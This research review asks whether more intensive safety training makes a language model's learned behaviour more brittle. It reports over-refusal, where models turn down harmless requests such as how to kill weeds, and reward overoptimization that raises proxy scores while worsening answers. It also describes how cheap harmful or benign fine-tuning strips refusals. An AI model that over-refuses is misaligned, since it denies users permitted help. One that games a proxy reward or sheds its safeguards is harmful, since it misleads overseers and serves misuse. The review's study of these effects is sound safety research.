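# Does more intensive safety training make a model's learned behaviour more brittle?

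## What the question means and how it can be tested

Safety training is any training meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests or behave well. Developers of the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude apply it before release, and it mostly works on plain requests. A released model will usually decline to help with a crime, for example. But anyone who can train the model further can weaken its refusals, sometimes for less than a dollar, and people have done so by accident while adapting a model to their own work.

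More safety training, whether that means more data, a longer run or an earlier start, might make a model's good behaviour harder to undo. Or it might instead make that behaviour narrower and quicker to break down. Experiments have found evidence for both, and some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "more" and "brittle" to mean several different things.

### From raw text to a model that refuses

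A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine each prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not consistently answer questions or refuse them.

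The model learns its habits in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers, which for safety are mostly refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Many developers add preference training between SFT and RL. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate scoring model.

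Most companies do not publish how much of their training data concerns safety. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data for every stage. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, roughly 90,000 (4%) of the 2.27 million or so SFT examples concerned safety, as did about 12,000 of the 200,000 DPO prompts. The RL set of about 105,000 prompts had no safety category. Yet the model's safety score rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after RL. The number of safety examples therefore only partly shows how training affects safety behaviour.

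A model can be trained further after its release. Some developers publish the weights, and others sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer uploads data and the company runs the training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this takes by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones.

### Ten examples, twenty cents

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made durability a research topic. The paper used 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded each model answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Its main measure was the share of instructions that drew a 5, the most harmful grade. This is a strict version of what most later work calls the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers.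 A lower ASR means a safer model.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a leading commercial model at the time, went from 1.8% to 88.8% after five epochs (passes through the data) on 10 harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20. Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat went from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and to 80.3% with 50. The 10-example run on Llama-2 updated the weights only five times.

Harmless data did damage too, though less. One epoch on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. (The starting figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo differs from the one above because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.)

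Qi and colleagues compared their handful of examples with the thousands or millions that developers had used for safety training, and inferred that safety training makes fairly superficial changes. The difference in scale is real, but the experiment did not compare lightly and heavily safety-trained versions of either model, so it cannot show whether ten times the safety training would have helped, hurt or made no difference.

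Studies were still finding this weakness in 2026. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found an effective attack on each of 21 open-weight models, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) again found that benign fine-tuning severely weakens refusals.

### What "more" can mean

The simplest measure of training intensity is the number of distinct safety examples. Another is the number of epochs, and the two are easy to confuse. For a demonstration in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama-2 base model for 50 epochs on 1,000 safety examples, which brought the training error almost to zero. The Olmo team trained on its whole SFT set, which included roughly 90,000 safety examples, and stopped after two epochs to avoid overfitting. Olmo's training therefore had less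 than four times as many total presentations of safety examples (roughly 180,000 against 50,000), but about ninety times as many distinct examples. The two regimes could plausibly produce different kinds of refusal.

Optimisation strength is how strongly each training pass changes the model. It depends partly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. DPO also has a setting, β, that keeps the trained model near its starting point. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) treats 0.1 as the usual value and 0.05 as more aggressive, since a lower β lets the model move further from that starting point.

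One can also ignore the inputs and measure how far the model actually moved. The standard yardstick is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For a prompt $x$, a trained model $\pi$ and a starting model $\pi_0$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where the sum runs over possible answers $y$. Identical models give zero. Suppose for simplicity that only two answers exist, refusing and complying, and that training raises the chance of refusal from 10% to 90%. The divergence is then $0.9\log 9 + 0.1\log\tfrac{1}{9}$, or about 1.76 with natural logarithms.

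Training that moves a model further from its starting point is not necessarily riskier. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes an RL method that looks for flat solutions, meaning ones whose reward changes little when the weights shift. With a looser penalty on KL divergence, the method found flatter solutions, which kept their reward better under later fine-tuning. The method was built to seek flatness, so ordinary RL may behave differently.

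The last kind of dose is the stage at which safety training starts. Safety data can be added during pre-training instead of afterwards, and the natural measure is then its share of the pre-training text.

These quantities tend to change together. Training on more examples for the same number of epochs means more weight updates, and usually more distance from the base model. A claim that extra safety training made a model brittle is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of them changed and what stayed fixed.

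Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the crudest test available, because post-training teaches far more than safety. Hossain and colleagues ran the same attacks on both kinds of model and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the post-trained models generally scored slightly better. At 4 billion parameters, the post-trained model averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, against 0.84 for the base model. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the post-trained models scored worse, most clearly at the smallest size. The team inspected the Llama outputs and found that refusal rates were about equal. The post-trained models seemed to score worse because they wrote better answers to the harmful requests.

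Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. They took one Llama-2 base model with and without safety SFT, then fine-tuned both versions on the same mixtures of harmful and ordinary data. The safety-trained version was slightly more resistant to the harmful data until its share of the mixture grew large. The experiment compares some safety training with none, so it cannot show whether additional safety training would increase resistance further.

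### What "brittle" can mean

A model's safety behaviour can fail even when its weights have not changed, because the behaviour covers only a narrow range of situations. Plaut tested 19 open-weight models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which a model acts through software tools. In one, the model is told to increase a patient's medication but not what the new dose should be. A safe model would look for the dose or ask for it. All 19 models scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity. The four that Plaut later trained had already been through safety training at their developers, which suggests that safety behaviour learned in chat does not carry over well to tasks that involve tools.

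The other meanings of brittleness involve a later disturbance to the model. In the strict sense, brittleness is how much safety behaviour a model loses under a fixed disturbance. The disturbance may be benign fine-tuning, on ordinary data, or harmful fine-tuning, on data chosen to remove safe behaviour. Huang and colleagues place both on one scale, the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning set, with benign fine-tuning at zero. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), which studies safety added during pre-training, uses a design that fits this scale. Its benign condition is one epoch on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Its harmful condition replaces a set fraction of those problems with unsafe questions and answers. The total number of examples stays the same, so any difference comes from the content of the data rather than its amount.

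Benign datasets differ in how much they affect safety. Huang and colleagues found that training on SST2, which asks a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, barely changed harmfulness, whereas Qi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca changed it a lot. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) identified one reason by having a small Llama model write its own answers to the questions in two ordinary datasets and then fine-tuning it on those answers. Safety fell far less than it did with human-written answers to the same questions, so how new the data is to the model seems to matter more than the act of fine-tuning.

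Longer fine-tuning does not always do more damage either. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training beyond one epoch often made little difference on English tests, because in some small models a little fine-tuning had already undone most of the safety training. In some tests in other languages, extra epochs even lowered compliance with harmful requests, perhaps because the models were losing the ability to answer anything well.

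Researchers disagree about why benign data has this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work. Safety training may affect only the first few tokens of an answer, or only a sparse set of weights. The much larger amount of pre-training may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour, or the new data may resemble the safety data too closely. Whether more safety training would help depends on the cause. If the cause is the pull of pre-training, more safety data should help counter it. If safety training affects only the opening words, adding more refusals of the same kind might not fix the problem.

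### Drop, final level and threshold

Suppose a researcher takes two models with different doses of safety training and disturbs both in the same way. The obvious measure of brittleness is the drop in safety, which is the ASR afterwards minus the ASR before. An alternative is the final level, which is the ASR afterwards alone. The two measures can rank the models differently, as these invented figures show.

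| | ASR before | ASR after | Drop in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, heavy safety training | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
| Model B, light safety training | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

Model A's attack success rate (ASR) rose more, so by that measure it is the more brittle of the two, but it is still the safer model to use. Heavier safety training usually lowers the starting ASR, which leaves more room for it to rise. A researcher who reports only the rise will therefore tend to find that heavy training makes models brittle, while one who reports only the final ASR will tend to find the opposite.

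A model may lose little safety under attack because it had little to begin with. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B started with a harmfulness score of 0.64 and reached 0.90 under the worst attack, a rise of 0.26. The base version started at 0.31 and rose by at least 0.55, since all the undefended models of that size ended between 0.86 and 0.90. The instruction-tuned model was the more harmful of the two before the attack, yet it would look much sturdier if judged only by how far its score rose.

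Those nearly equal endpoints point to another difficulty, which is that a strong enough disturbance shrinks every difference. Hossain and colleagues also tested Booster, a form of safety training designed to withstand later fine-tuning. Against a deliberately weakened attack, a tuned version of Booster cut one model's final harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every model ended at 0.82 or higher with every version of the two defences in that comparison.

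Measuring a threshold avoids part of this problem. The threshold is how much fine-tuning a model can take before its harmfulness passes a fixed limit. Rosati and colleagues (2024) define this formally in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. The defender picks a maximum acceptable harmfulness, φ. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful fine-tuning takes it past φ, and weak resistance if passing φ takes at least some stated number of training steps, ideally more than an attacker can carry out. Because a model that can no longer learn anything would also look safe by this measure, they add a condition called trainability, which requires the model to learn a harmless task in about as many steps as an undefended one.

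Plaut uses a ratio instead. Four models received safety training by DPO on the ToolEmu tasks and then a second round of DPO for helpfulness, all through LoRA. Writing $S$ for the safety score,

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the second round removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. The average was 0.84, so benign fine-tuning can leave most of a safety gain in place, at least for this sort of task. However, Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective. The average was the same at both values of β, but this does not show that optimisation strength is irrelevant, because each run used the same β for both rounds. Stronger safety training was therefore always followed by stronger helpfulness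 training.

All these measures are noisy. Fraser and colleagues trained 150 model checkpoints, changing details that ought not to matter. In the worst case, a model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings answered either 73% or 82% of unsafe requests after four epochs, depending on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. The eight-point difference between the drops of models A and B is smaller than that nine-point gap, so it could be noise. A comparison of doses with only one run per dose deserves little weight unless the effect is large.

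### Why the dose might matter

Three mechanisms from the wider study of neural networks give reasons to expect an effect, and they do not agree on its direction.

Overoptimization means optimizing a stand-in measure of quality so far that true quality falls. In safety training, this would make behaviour narrow, because the model would fit its particular refusal examples or whatever its scorer rewards, and then fail on requests that look different from those in training.

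Sharpness is how steeply the loss (the error that training reduces) rises when the weights change slightly. If heavier safety training leaves the weights at a sharp point, even a small update on benign data will make the model much less safe.

Loss of plasticity is a reduced ability to learn new things after long training, as distinct from forgetting old ones. It may make safety behaviour more durable rather than more brittle, because a model that struggles to learn anything useful would also struggle to learn to stop refusing.

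## How far a reward can be pushed before behaviour gets worse

RL needs a score for every answer, and human raters are too slow and expensive to supply them all. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and optimise the language model against its scores. Because those scores only approximate human judgement, optimising too far can raise them while making the answers worse. This overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

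In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far optimisation can go before true quality falls. Their experiment tested general answer quality, not refusals, but later work on overoptimisation still builds on it.

### A large model in place of the human judge

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard for true quality. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score during training.

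They optimised using RL, which changes the model's weights, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which does not. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, and the KL divergence from the starting model is exactly $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. This is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

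One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy scored 10 answers, the highest-scoring was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 answers was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic (the highest-scoring of 30,000 was a decent answer about potholes), but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

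### The two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let $R$ be the average gold score, with the starting model at zero. The fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Roughly, $a$ is how fast quality improves at first and $b$ is how fast that improvement wears off. Both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial, not from theory, but they did test the best-of-n curve. They settled on it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The RL curve cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

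Each peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

(One caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.) For RL the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, which is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$. Hence

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The score falls to 0.8 at $d = 4$, the same as at $d = 1$, and the whole gain is gone at $d = 5$. Best-of-n always loses its entire gain at twice the distance of its peak, while the RL curve does so at $e$ (about 2.7) times the distance of its own peak.

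Gao and colleagues think this fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a certain length. Random error alone would not cause the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus ordinary noise, some of the optimisation would go towards the noise, but the gold score would still rise slowly.

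### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. In the RL runs, the same value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, but $b$ shrank as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and was higher. The size of the language model mattered much less, with the 1.2 and 6 billion parameter versions peaking at almost the same KL divergence.

Training a proxy on four times as many distinct comparisons also raised the final gold score substantially, but training it on the same comparisons for four epochs instead of one did not change the score.

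Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. At a given distance from that point, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it had only the effect of stopping training earlier. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives some reason to take the warning seriously. In its experiments, well-tuned training with the penalty kept the model close to its starting point. When a bonus for varied output replaced the penalty, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized badly at KL divergences where both a smaller and a larger model from the same family did not immediately collapse. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be too loose for another.

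The problem also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied these methods, and the review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises its finding as a similar decline at high KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

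$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Ten times as much preference data raises the useful limit on $K$ by only about 2.3.

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted square root of $\log M$ fitted very well, although plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. In these tests, they selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written and did not do any RL training.

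In safety training, therefore, further optimisation against a fixed set of judgements eventually makes behaviour worse, but adding judgements allows more optimisation before that happens.

### Refusing harmless requests

SFT on refusals has no reward model, but the refusals are a proxy for the broader ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that hasn't learned this distinction usually over-refuses, turning down harmless requests because they look like harmful ones. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, includes harmless questions such as how to kill weeds.

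In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, an early study that directly varied the amount of safety data, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained three base models. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made the models much less harmful, and scores on standard ability tests barely changed with any amount. But with 2,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave over-cautious answers to more than half of the XSTest questions. The test had only 50 questions, so the exact share is uncertain.

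Over-refusal is easy to miss on ordinary requests. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) found that false refusals rose with the share of safety data, but the rate on normal prompts was still only around 0.05% when the team used all of its safety data. The rate was much higher on prompts written to sound alarming, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

Extra epochs of training on a narrow topic can make a model refuse far too broadly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on refusals of harmful political requests. By the fourth epoch, the model's rate of unsafe answers across a broader set of tests had fallen from 26% to 0.1%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest had risen from 2% to 74%.

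Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation. When a model trains on refusing a prompt $x$, its chance of refusing another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity $K(x', x)$, which measures how far a weight update made for one prompt also alters the output for the other:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x).$$

Researchers repeated Bianchi and colleagues' recipe on three newer models, using 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary examples. Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes stayed very similar throughout training, so refusal rates for both rose together. The smallest model's probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through training.

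### The same dose with different contents

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show that over-refusal depends heavily on the wording of safety examples, not only on their number. They split each safety answer into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reason for refusing, then trained four base models on the refusal, the reason or both. The table gives the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that each model answered after 256 safety examples and after 2,048.

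| Base model | Stock refusal only | Refusal and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% → 18% | 40% → 34% | 65% → 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 43% | 52% → 48% | 76% → 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% → 39% | 48% → 43% | 68% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% → 19% | 47% → 37% | 71% → 56% |

Increasing the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 improved safety very little on plain harmful requests. Every version answered at most 6% of them after 256 examples and at most 4% after 2,048. The extra examples greatly increased over-refusal in models trained on stock refusals, but did not increase it in Llama trained on reasons alone. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports a similar effect with Llama-2-7B: as a larger share of the safety examples included reasoning about the request, false refusals fell steadily and safety stayed the same.

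Over-refusal also depends on the rest of the training mix. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that over-refusal in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model nearly doubled when its developers raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 and kept the number of general examples fixed. This change also cut the share of general data from about 49% to 10.6%, and restoring that share fixed most of the problem. When the developers tested a range of shares, over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. Those percentages match a test of 34 prompts, in which case the final rise is two prompts and could easily be chance.

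Adding harmless look-alike prompts works better still. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, either alone or with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of attacks. The harmless prompts cut refusals of similar benign requests from 74–84% to 30–51%, but raised the attack success rate on one set of attacks by 3 to 5 percentage points. Both runs used the same number of safety examples, so Bianchi and colleagues' result is best read as applying to training that adds refusals without also adding examples of when not to refuse.

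More safety data does not always lower the ASR either. *DataRx* (2026) added safety examples to later fine-tuning on school maths problems. With one safety dataset, a few examples reduced the ASR sharply, but larger shares sometimes raised it again. With another, safety got worse as the share grew. The paper suggests that noisy examples in one dataset and narrow coverage in the other may explain these results, but it does not establish either explanation.

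### Does an overoptimized model lose its training more easily?

The experiments on reward and refusal doses do not show that too much training makes behaviour brittle, even where it makes behaviour worse. Gao and colleagues, Bianchi and colleagues, and Kim and Kim all tested their models as the training left them, with no later fine-tuning that would reveal brittleness. The bad behaviour of a model past the peak of its reward curve could be easy or hard to change.

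More intensive safety training could plausibly make a model's behaviour more brittle, but Lu and colleagues' account explains only why the behaviour is fragile in general, not why more training would increase that fragility. If stock refusals teach a model to react to alarming words, its safety may rest on a shallow association that a little fine-tuning can break. On Lu and colleagues' account, the model represents harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes so similarly that later training on answering the look-alikes should also make it more willing to answer harmful prompts. But they found that this similarity was roughly constant during safety training, so the same problem would arise after light safety training as well as heavy.

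Over-refusal might even provide some protection, because a model that refuses anything faintly alarming may have to lose many unnecessary refusals before it starts answering dangerous requests. None of these studies tested this, and such a model would still be unpleasant to use.

A limit on KL divergence matters for the durability of safety training when it applies to the later fine-tuning. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives on models that had already been through their developers' safety training, using the same benign data and between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. The experiment varied the later fine-tuning but not the amount of safety training, so it cannot show whether heavier safety training would have held up better or worse.

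Up to 50,000 tokens, the choice of training objective made little difference to safety. From about 200,000, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round refusals) rose fastest with SFT and DPO. It rose more slowly with a KL penalty and was lowest with ORPO, which combines SFT with a comparison between good and bad answers. Narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic traits increased clearly under SFT and DPO at 400,000 tokens and above, but showed no significant change at any token budget under the KL penalty or ORPO.

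The evidence for the KL penalty is stronger on personality than on jailbreaks. Averaged over all attacks and training lengths on the maths data, the KL-penalised version of Llama-3.1-8B had the highest attack success rate of the six versions, at 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for SFT and 6.8% for ORPO. On the other three datasets, the differences were within the margin of error. ORPO's objective may explain its lower rate, but so may its training data, which included unsafe answers marked as ones to avoid. DPO's training data also included such answers, but DPO did not benefit in the same way.

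## The rebound experiment: more safe examples, faster reversal

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models different amounts of safety training and then trained them to give unsafe answers. The models with the most safety training lost their safe behaviour fastest. This is the most direct evidence that extra safety training makes behaviour more brittle.

Elasticity is the paper's term for a model's tendency to drift back towards its pre-training behaviour under further fine-tuning. The paper divides it into resistance, a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the faster return of models that have had more safety training. The experiment gives reasonable support for rebound in two small models, but the paper's theory of elasticity, which is based on data compression, does not predict rebound.

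### Safe answers first, unsafe answers second

The main experiment used two base models, Llama2-7B and Google's Gemma-2B. The safety data came from BeaverTails, a collection of questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Ji and colleagues trained copies of each model on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe examples, then trained those copies on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 unsafe examples. A separate model rated the answers to a reserved set of prompts, and the average rating was the safety score.

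They repeated the design with IMDb film reviews, which are only an analogy for safety. The model received the first two to eight tokens of a review and wrote the rest. The first round of training used positive reviews and the second used negative ones. A classifier then measured the share of continuations that were positive.

On both tasks, the copies with more positive training scored better than the others before the negative training and worse than them after it. The worse final scores matter more here than the steeper fall. The paper shows these scores as curves, without a table of values. finisky's blog post *ACL 2025 Best Paper* describes the curves for the copies with the most positive training as falling fastest, then slowing markedly near the original base model's score. If all the curves level off near the same score, the final gap between the copies is probably much smaller than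 the initial fall.

Ji and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each safety-trained model and its base model, then counted how many unsafe examples it took to bring that divergence below 0.01.

| Safe examples in training | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B: KL divergence from base | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama2-7B: unsafe examples needed to return | 961 | 844 | 801 | 729 |
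| Gemma-2B: KL divergence from base | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B: unsafe examples needed to return | 923 | 853 | 709 | 598 |

Ten times as much safety data reduced the number of unsafe examples needed to reverse the training by 24% for Llama and 35% for Gemma. Individual fine-tuning runs are noisy, but the number fell with each increase in safety data in both models. If the amount of safety data made no difference, the four counts would fall in this order by chance 1 time in 24 for one model and 1 time in 576 for both.

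The same table shows that reversing safety training does not always take far less data than the training itself. The paper defines "inverse alignment" as a return to the original behaviour using far less data than the safety training used. The heavily trained Llama meets this definition, since 729 unsafe examples reversed the effect of 10,000 safe ones, but the lightly trained Llama does not, since it needed 961 unsafe examples to reverse the effect of 1,000 safe ones.

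Ji and colleagues also found rebound when they changed the training method in the second round. On the IMDb task with Llama2-7B, they replaced SFT with DPO, KTO and SimPO (two related preference methods), and PPO (a standard form of RL). Models with more positive training still lost the positive behaviour faster. However, the first round was always SFT, so the experiment does not show whether more RL or DPO in that round would have the same effect.

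Another variation reversed the order, with training on negative reviews first. Models with more negative training had worse scores before the positive training but better scores after it than models with less. Rebound therefore occurs whether the first round is positive or negative. If the same holds for safety data, heavier harmful training would also be easier to reverse.

### Larger models and longer pre-training

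Ji and colleagues next tested Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. On both IMDb and BeaverTails, the larger the model, the faster its score fell at first under negative training and the more slowly afterwards. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed elasticity in a separate IMDb test.

The tests of pre-training length used public checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. Checkpoints with more pre-training also lost their positive training faster at first. The IMDb tests included earlier checkpoints too. At 0.1 trillion tokens, negative data barely changed the model's output, but the effect was clear by 0.5 trillion. Experiments on the Allen Institute's OLMo models are consistent with these results on long pre-training.

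Each line in the main plots of model size and pre-training length averages over all four amounts of positive data. The plots show that larger or longer-pre-trained models lose their fine-tuning faster on average, but not whether extra safety training speeds up that loss more in these models. A 7-billion-parameter model could be more brittle than a 0.5-billion-parameter one at every amount of positive data, even if adding data affected both equally.

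### The resistance test and its small gaps

The test for resistance measures whether it is easier to train a model back towards its starting point than further away from it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a base model for one epoch, saved a checkpoint after each third of the data, and generated answers to a set of held-out prompts with each checkpoint. They then trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers (the forward direction) and the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers (the inverse direction). A lower training loss meant that the new data was easier for the model to fit.

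They did this with three base models and three datasets (Alpaca, BeaverTails and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions). They compared three pairs of checkpoints for each combination of model and dataset, and the inverse direction had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons.

Many of the gaps were very small. For Llama3-8B on safety data, the first comparison gave 0.2097 in the inverse direction and 0.2156 in the forward direction, a difference of less than 3%. Six of the nine gaps on safety data were below 0.01. The smallest gap overall was for Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA (0.1719 against 0.1721), and the largest was for Llama3-8B on Alpaca (0.2268 against 0.3229).

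The consistency is hard to attribute to chance, but it may not reflect a tendency to return to the original behaviour. The two directions use different target answers, and some answers are easier to predict than others. If earlier checkpoints wrote simpler or more repetitive answers, training on those answers would give a lower loss whichever direction the model was being trained in. A further check on Llama2-7B used KL divergence instead of training loss and found wider gaps, such as 0.28 against 0.46 for one pair of checkpoints, but it still compared different target answers.

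Resistance is a separate claim from rebound. Even if it were always easier to return a model to its earlier behaviour than to train it away from that behaviour, extra safety training could still make the return take longer.

### Training as compression

The theory starts from the fact that a model good at predicting text can also compress it. An efficient code stores a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training that improves a model's predictions therefore shortens the code for its training data.

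Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree in which each path from the root to a leaf is one response, weighted by its probability. They assume that a model of limited size learns only the top $d$ layers of this tree. Huffman coding, which gives common items short codes and rare items long ones, then determines how much the model can compress each response. The compression rate $\gamma$ is the compressed length divided by the original length, with a correction that makes datasets comparable. A higher $\gamma$ means a worse fit.

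The elasticity theorem concerns three datasets: the pre-training data $D_1$, the alignment data $D_2$ (here, the safety examples) and the disturbance $D_3$, which is the later fine-tuning data. Two ratios describe their sizes:

$$l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1, \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1.$$

The disturbance must be much smaller than the safety data, and the safety data much smaller than the pre-training data. As the disturbance grows, the theorem relates the changes in the two compression rates by

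$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". If the pre-training set is a million times the size of the safety set, the fit to the safety data changes about a million times as much as the fit to the pre-training data, and in the opposite direction.

The factor $k$ comes from the difference in dataset size. Before the disturbance, the model is the best joint fit to $D_1$ and $D_2$, so their total code length, proportional to $k\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$, is at its minimum. A very small change near a minimum leaves the total almost unchanged, so an increase in one dataset's code length is nearly offset by a decrease in the other's. The pre-training data has $k$ times as many examples, so its change per example is about $k$ times smaller.

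The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force on both, and the softer spring stretches more. Dataset size takes the place of stiffness and the change in KL divergence takes the place of stretch:

$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Pre-training is the stiff spring and safety training the soft one, so a disturbance mostly stretches the safety training.

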